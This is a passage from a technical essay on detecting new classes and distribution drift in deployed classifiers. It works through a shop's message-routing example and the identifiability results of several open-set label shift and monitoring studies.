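Hallberg Szabadváry leaves open which scores allow such hidden changes. The proof by Jaziri and colleagues largely settles the question for fixed scores, because it covers almost any score that gives different inputs the same value. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2025) calculates how far p-values depart from uniformity after a change, but it treats the scores as the data, so its results apply only to changes that affect the scores. Scores that keep learning from new data might be less likely to miss a change, though Hallberg Szabadváry calls this speculative.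 An attacker who knows a fixed score could also design a change that it misses.

### A new class that looks familiar

A new class can go undetected if the features don't record what makes it different from the known ones. Suppose the shop's features count only words that help separate delivery, billing and returns. Questions about the recalled kettle mention faults and sending things back, so their features might have the same distribution as those of returns messages. If so, their p-values for returns are uniform, and the classifier labels them returns with typical credibility.

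If 100 of the day's 1,000 messages are about the recall, the shop flags about 50 messages at a threshold of 0.05, and only five of them concern the recall. The only visible sign is that the classifier labels about 190 messages as returns instead of 100, but a rise in ordinary returns would produce the same increase.

Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and found that its internal features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats. To measure what information the features have lost, they also train an "oracle", a simple classifier that learns from examples of both the known and the unfamiliar images. If even the oracle confuses the two, the features don't distinguish them, at least not in a way that a straight boundary could use.

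Better features can solve that problem, but they don't help when the known and new classes produce identical inputs. Suppose 30 customers a day write "How do I return my kettle?" because they dislike the colour, and 20 write the same words because of the recall. Any rule based on the text treats all 50 messages alike, so it is wrong about at least 20 of them. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general when the known and new distributions overlap. The shop would need other information, such as whether the customer had bought the recalled model.

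### One stream, several explanations

Even when the inputs clearly change, they may not show whether a new class caused the change. Suppose the shop gets 100 returns messages on an ordinary day, 90 about wrong sizes and 10 about broken goods. One week, it gets 45 messages a day that look like the first kind and 55 that look like the second, while delivery and billing stay the same. At least three explanations fit:

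| Explanation | 45 messages about wrong sizes | 55 messages about broken goods |
|---|---|---|
| Returns have changed | 45 returns | 55 returns |
| New class with 50 messages | 45 returns | 5 returns, 50 recall |
| New class with 80 messages | 18 returns, 27 recall | 2 returns, 53 recall |

In the first case, a supplier may have sent a bad batch, and the classifier still handles every message correctly. In the second, the classifier sends 50 messages a day to the wrong team. Yet all three explanations produce the same messages, and therefore the same p-values, clusters and alarms. The share of the new class is not identifiable, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it.

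Scores from real detectors are also ambiguous about the kind of change. Jaziri and colleagues plotted the scores of several kinds of unfamiliar image. Each kind's scores stood out from those of the known images but overlapped heavily with those of the other kinds. Mirrored pictures of known classes tended to score closer to the known images than butterflies or handwritten digits did, so the scores gave only a hint about the kind of change.

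### Assumptions that restore an answer

To choose among the explanations, the shop has to assume something about the classes. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) assumes that the known classes may become more or less common and that a new class may arrive, but that each known class looks the same as before. That last assumption rules out the first explanation, because it means that 90% of returns messages are still about wrong sizes.

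The other two explanations remain possible. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that one can always shrink every known class by the same factor and count the removed messages as part of the new class. In the third explanation, only returns shrink this way, from 50 messages to 20.

The shop can work out how many messages are new if it makes a second assumption, that recall messages (the new class) are never about wrong sizes. All 45 messages about wrong sizes are then returns. They make up 90% of returns, so there are 45/0.9 = 50 returns messages, and the other 50 are new. A message that looks like a complaint about broken goods then belongs to the new class with probability 50/55, or 91%.

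The general condition, which Garg and colleagues call strong positivity, is that each known class has some inputs that come from no other class, known or new. For example, inputs with tracking numbers might come only from the delivery class, and inputs with card numbers only from billing. Under a weaker condition, some inputs never come from the new class, and the known classes may share those inputs as long as their patterns on them differ enough to be told apart. Garg and colleagues prove that this weaker condition is necessary but not sufficient, because two different sets of inputs can both satisfy it and lead to different answers. Another condition, separability, is also sufficient. It requires that the new class share no inputs with the known classes and that the known classes have distinct patterns.

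In practice, estimating each known class's share separately and subtracting the total from 100% badly underestimates the new class's share, because the errors add up. PULSE first estimates the new proportions of the known classes, resamples the old data to match, and then looks for what the resampled data doesn't account for. It improved accuracy by 10% to 25% over earlier methods.

Liu, Liu and colleagues object that strong positivity and separability are hard to enforce and that even normal distributions violate them, since every normal curve overlaps every other. They allow overlap but restrict the shape of the classes. If f₀ is the density of one known class, every other class, including the new one, must have a density of the form

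f(x) = f₀(x) × exp(α + β · φ(x)),

where φ(x) is a list of features chosen in advance. The method estimates α and β for each class and places no restriction on f₀. Normal curves with equal spread have this form with φ(x) = x. A new class that secretly includes 30 ordinary returns messages, as the third explanation's does, would be a mixture of two such curves, and a mixture generally lacks the required form. The assumption needs detailed features, however. With only the table's two kinds of message, any split between them has the required form, so the assumption excludes nothing.

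In simulations that satisfied this model, with a new class making up 40% of the data, the estimates averaged over 1,000 runs were within 1% of the true shares, but a single estimate of the new class's share was typically off by about 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals contained the truth 93% to 95% of the time. In a dataset of mobile phones, where the most expensive of four price classes was missing from training, the method estimated that class's share at 41.4%, with an interval from 38.7% to 44.2%, when the true share was 40%. Because the new class was this large in both tests, they provide little evidence of how accurate the method would be for a topic with 2% of the traffic.

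### When the known classes drift too

Both approaches assume that the known classes look the same as before, but concept drift can violate that assumption. In the earlier drift model, every score rises by d = 0.5, which multiplies the density of the old scores by exp(0.5z − 0.125). Liu, Liu and colleagues allow exactly this form for a new class. Their model would therefore fit the drifted scores perfectly with a new class that had replaced all the traffic, although no new class had arrived.

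Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, prove that strong positivity no longer suffices once the known classes can drift. Their example has two known classes and four kinds of input. In terms of the shop:

| | Kind A | Kind B | Kind C | Kind D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, old data | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Billing, old data | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
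| All new traffic | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

All messages from the known classes may now be of kind C, with kind D as the new class, or the reverse. Strong positivity holds in both cases because A belongs only to delivery and B only to billing, but nobody sends those messages any more. The labelled data and the new traffic are also the same in both cases, so a method that is wrong about 10% of messages in one is wrong about 90% in the other. No method can therefore guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss.

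Chaudhari and colleagues make two assumptions to distinguish drift from a new class. The first is that the known classes can drift only among kinds of input that already occurred in the training data. The second is that the new class is separable from everything the known classes produce, before or after the drift. Under these assumptions, an input belongs to the new class exactly when its kind did not occur in the training data.

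In the earlier returns example, these assumptions imply that no new class has arrived, because complaints about broken goods had occurred before. Garg and colleagues' assumptions imply that a new class has arrived and accounts for 50 messages a day. Only the assumptions differ, not the data, so the shop has to read some of the messages to find out which assumptions are right. The factory's new camera would break Chaudhari's first assumption. Its pictures are unlike any earlier ones, so they would count as a new class.

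CoLOR is designed to flag as much of the new data as possible while flagging no more than 1% of the old data. This limit makes it less likely to flag drifted inputs, because similar inputs appear in the old data. A classifier trained only to tell old data from new may detect the drift instead of the new class. In a test with indoor scenes as the known classes and outdoor scenes as the new class, both methods found the new class almost perfectly when the indoor scenes didn't drift. When they did, average precision (roughly the share of flags that are correct, across thresholds) fell from 0.99 to 0.91 for CoLOR and from 1.00 to 0.54 for the other classifier.

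CoLOR did worse on other data, with an average precision of 0.54 on product reviews, which didn't fully satisfy the separability assumption, and 0.33 on small photographs. Chaudhari and colleagues also report that all the competing methods failed when the new class made up less than 1% of the data, and a recall that brings three messages a day is well below that share.

### Monitoring as an early warning

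A defender of monitoring can reply that real changes rarely affect only the labels. For example, after the shop reassigns refunds, misdirected customers may write again to ask why nobody has answered, and those messages differ from earlier ones. The inputs and the labelling also changed together in the INSECTS stream.

The main test of CALD supports this reply. It covers 14 datasets with mostly natural shifts, and accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points on seven of them. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, CALD detected at least 99% of the changed batches on six of these seven datasets and 71% on the last. These figures use the better of two networks for each dataset. With TabPFN alone, detection fell to 19% and 46% on two of the six. Even a simple monitor based on the classifier's top probability detected between 74% and 100% of the changed batches on all seven. These harmful changes were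 therefore clearly detectable from the inputs.

However, the datasets are a biased sample. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues built the benchmark from shifts in the inputs, so it can't show how often harmful changes leave the inputs unchanged.

An alarm may not mean that accuracy has fallen. On a set of income data, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, yet the top-probability monitor raised an alarm for every batch. CALD correctly raised no alarms there, but on two other datasets with little or no loss of accuracy, it raised alarms for at least 92% of batches with either network. When only the inputs shift, accuracy changes only if more or fewer of them fall where the classifier makes mistakes, but a monitor reacts to movement anywhere. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues reduced alarms on harmless batches by also requiring a drop in the classifier's confidence. With TabPFN, this raised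 the share of harmless batches without an alarm from 50% to 83% and lowered detection of harmful ones only from 80% to 77%. The extra check would fail if the classifier were overconfident.

Long-running systems may raise alarms constantly. In the loan data, ordinary drift over the years pushed Solozobov's combined severity score to its maximum, so it could not reflect further damage, although the separate statistics still could. Solozobov also cites a 2022 study of supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every drift test gave a highly significant result but none of the results mattered in practice.

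The more often harmful changes disturb the inputs, the more reassuring it is when the monitor raises no alarm. Suppose a harmful change occurs in one month in ten, and the monitor raises an alarm in 95% of the months when such a change disturbs the inputs and in 10% of all other months. If 90% of harmful changes disturb the inputs, a month without an alarm has less than a 2% chance of containing a harmful change. If only half do, the chance is 5.5%. No published study appears to have measured what share of harmful changes disturb the inputs.

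A few labels can reveal some of what p-values miss. If the shop labels 60 random messages a day, it should find about eight errors on the first day after refunds move, compared with about two on an ordinary day, provided the staff labeling them know about the new rule.
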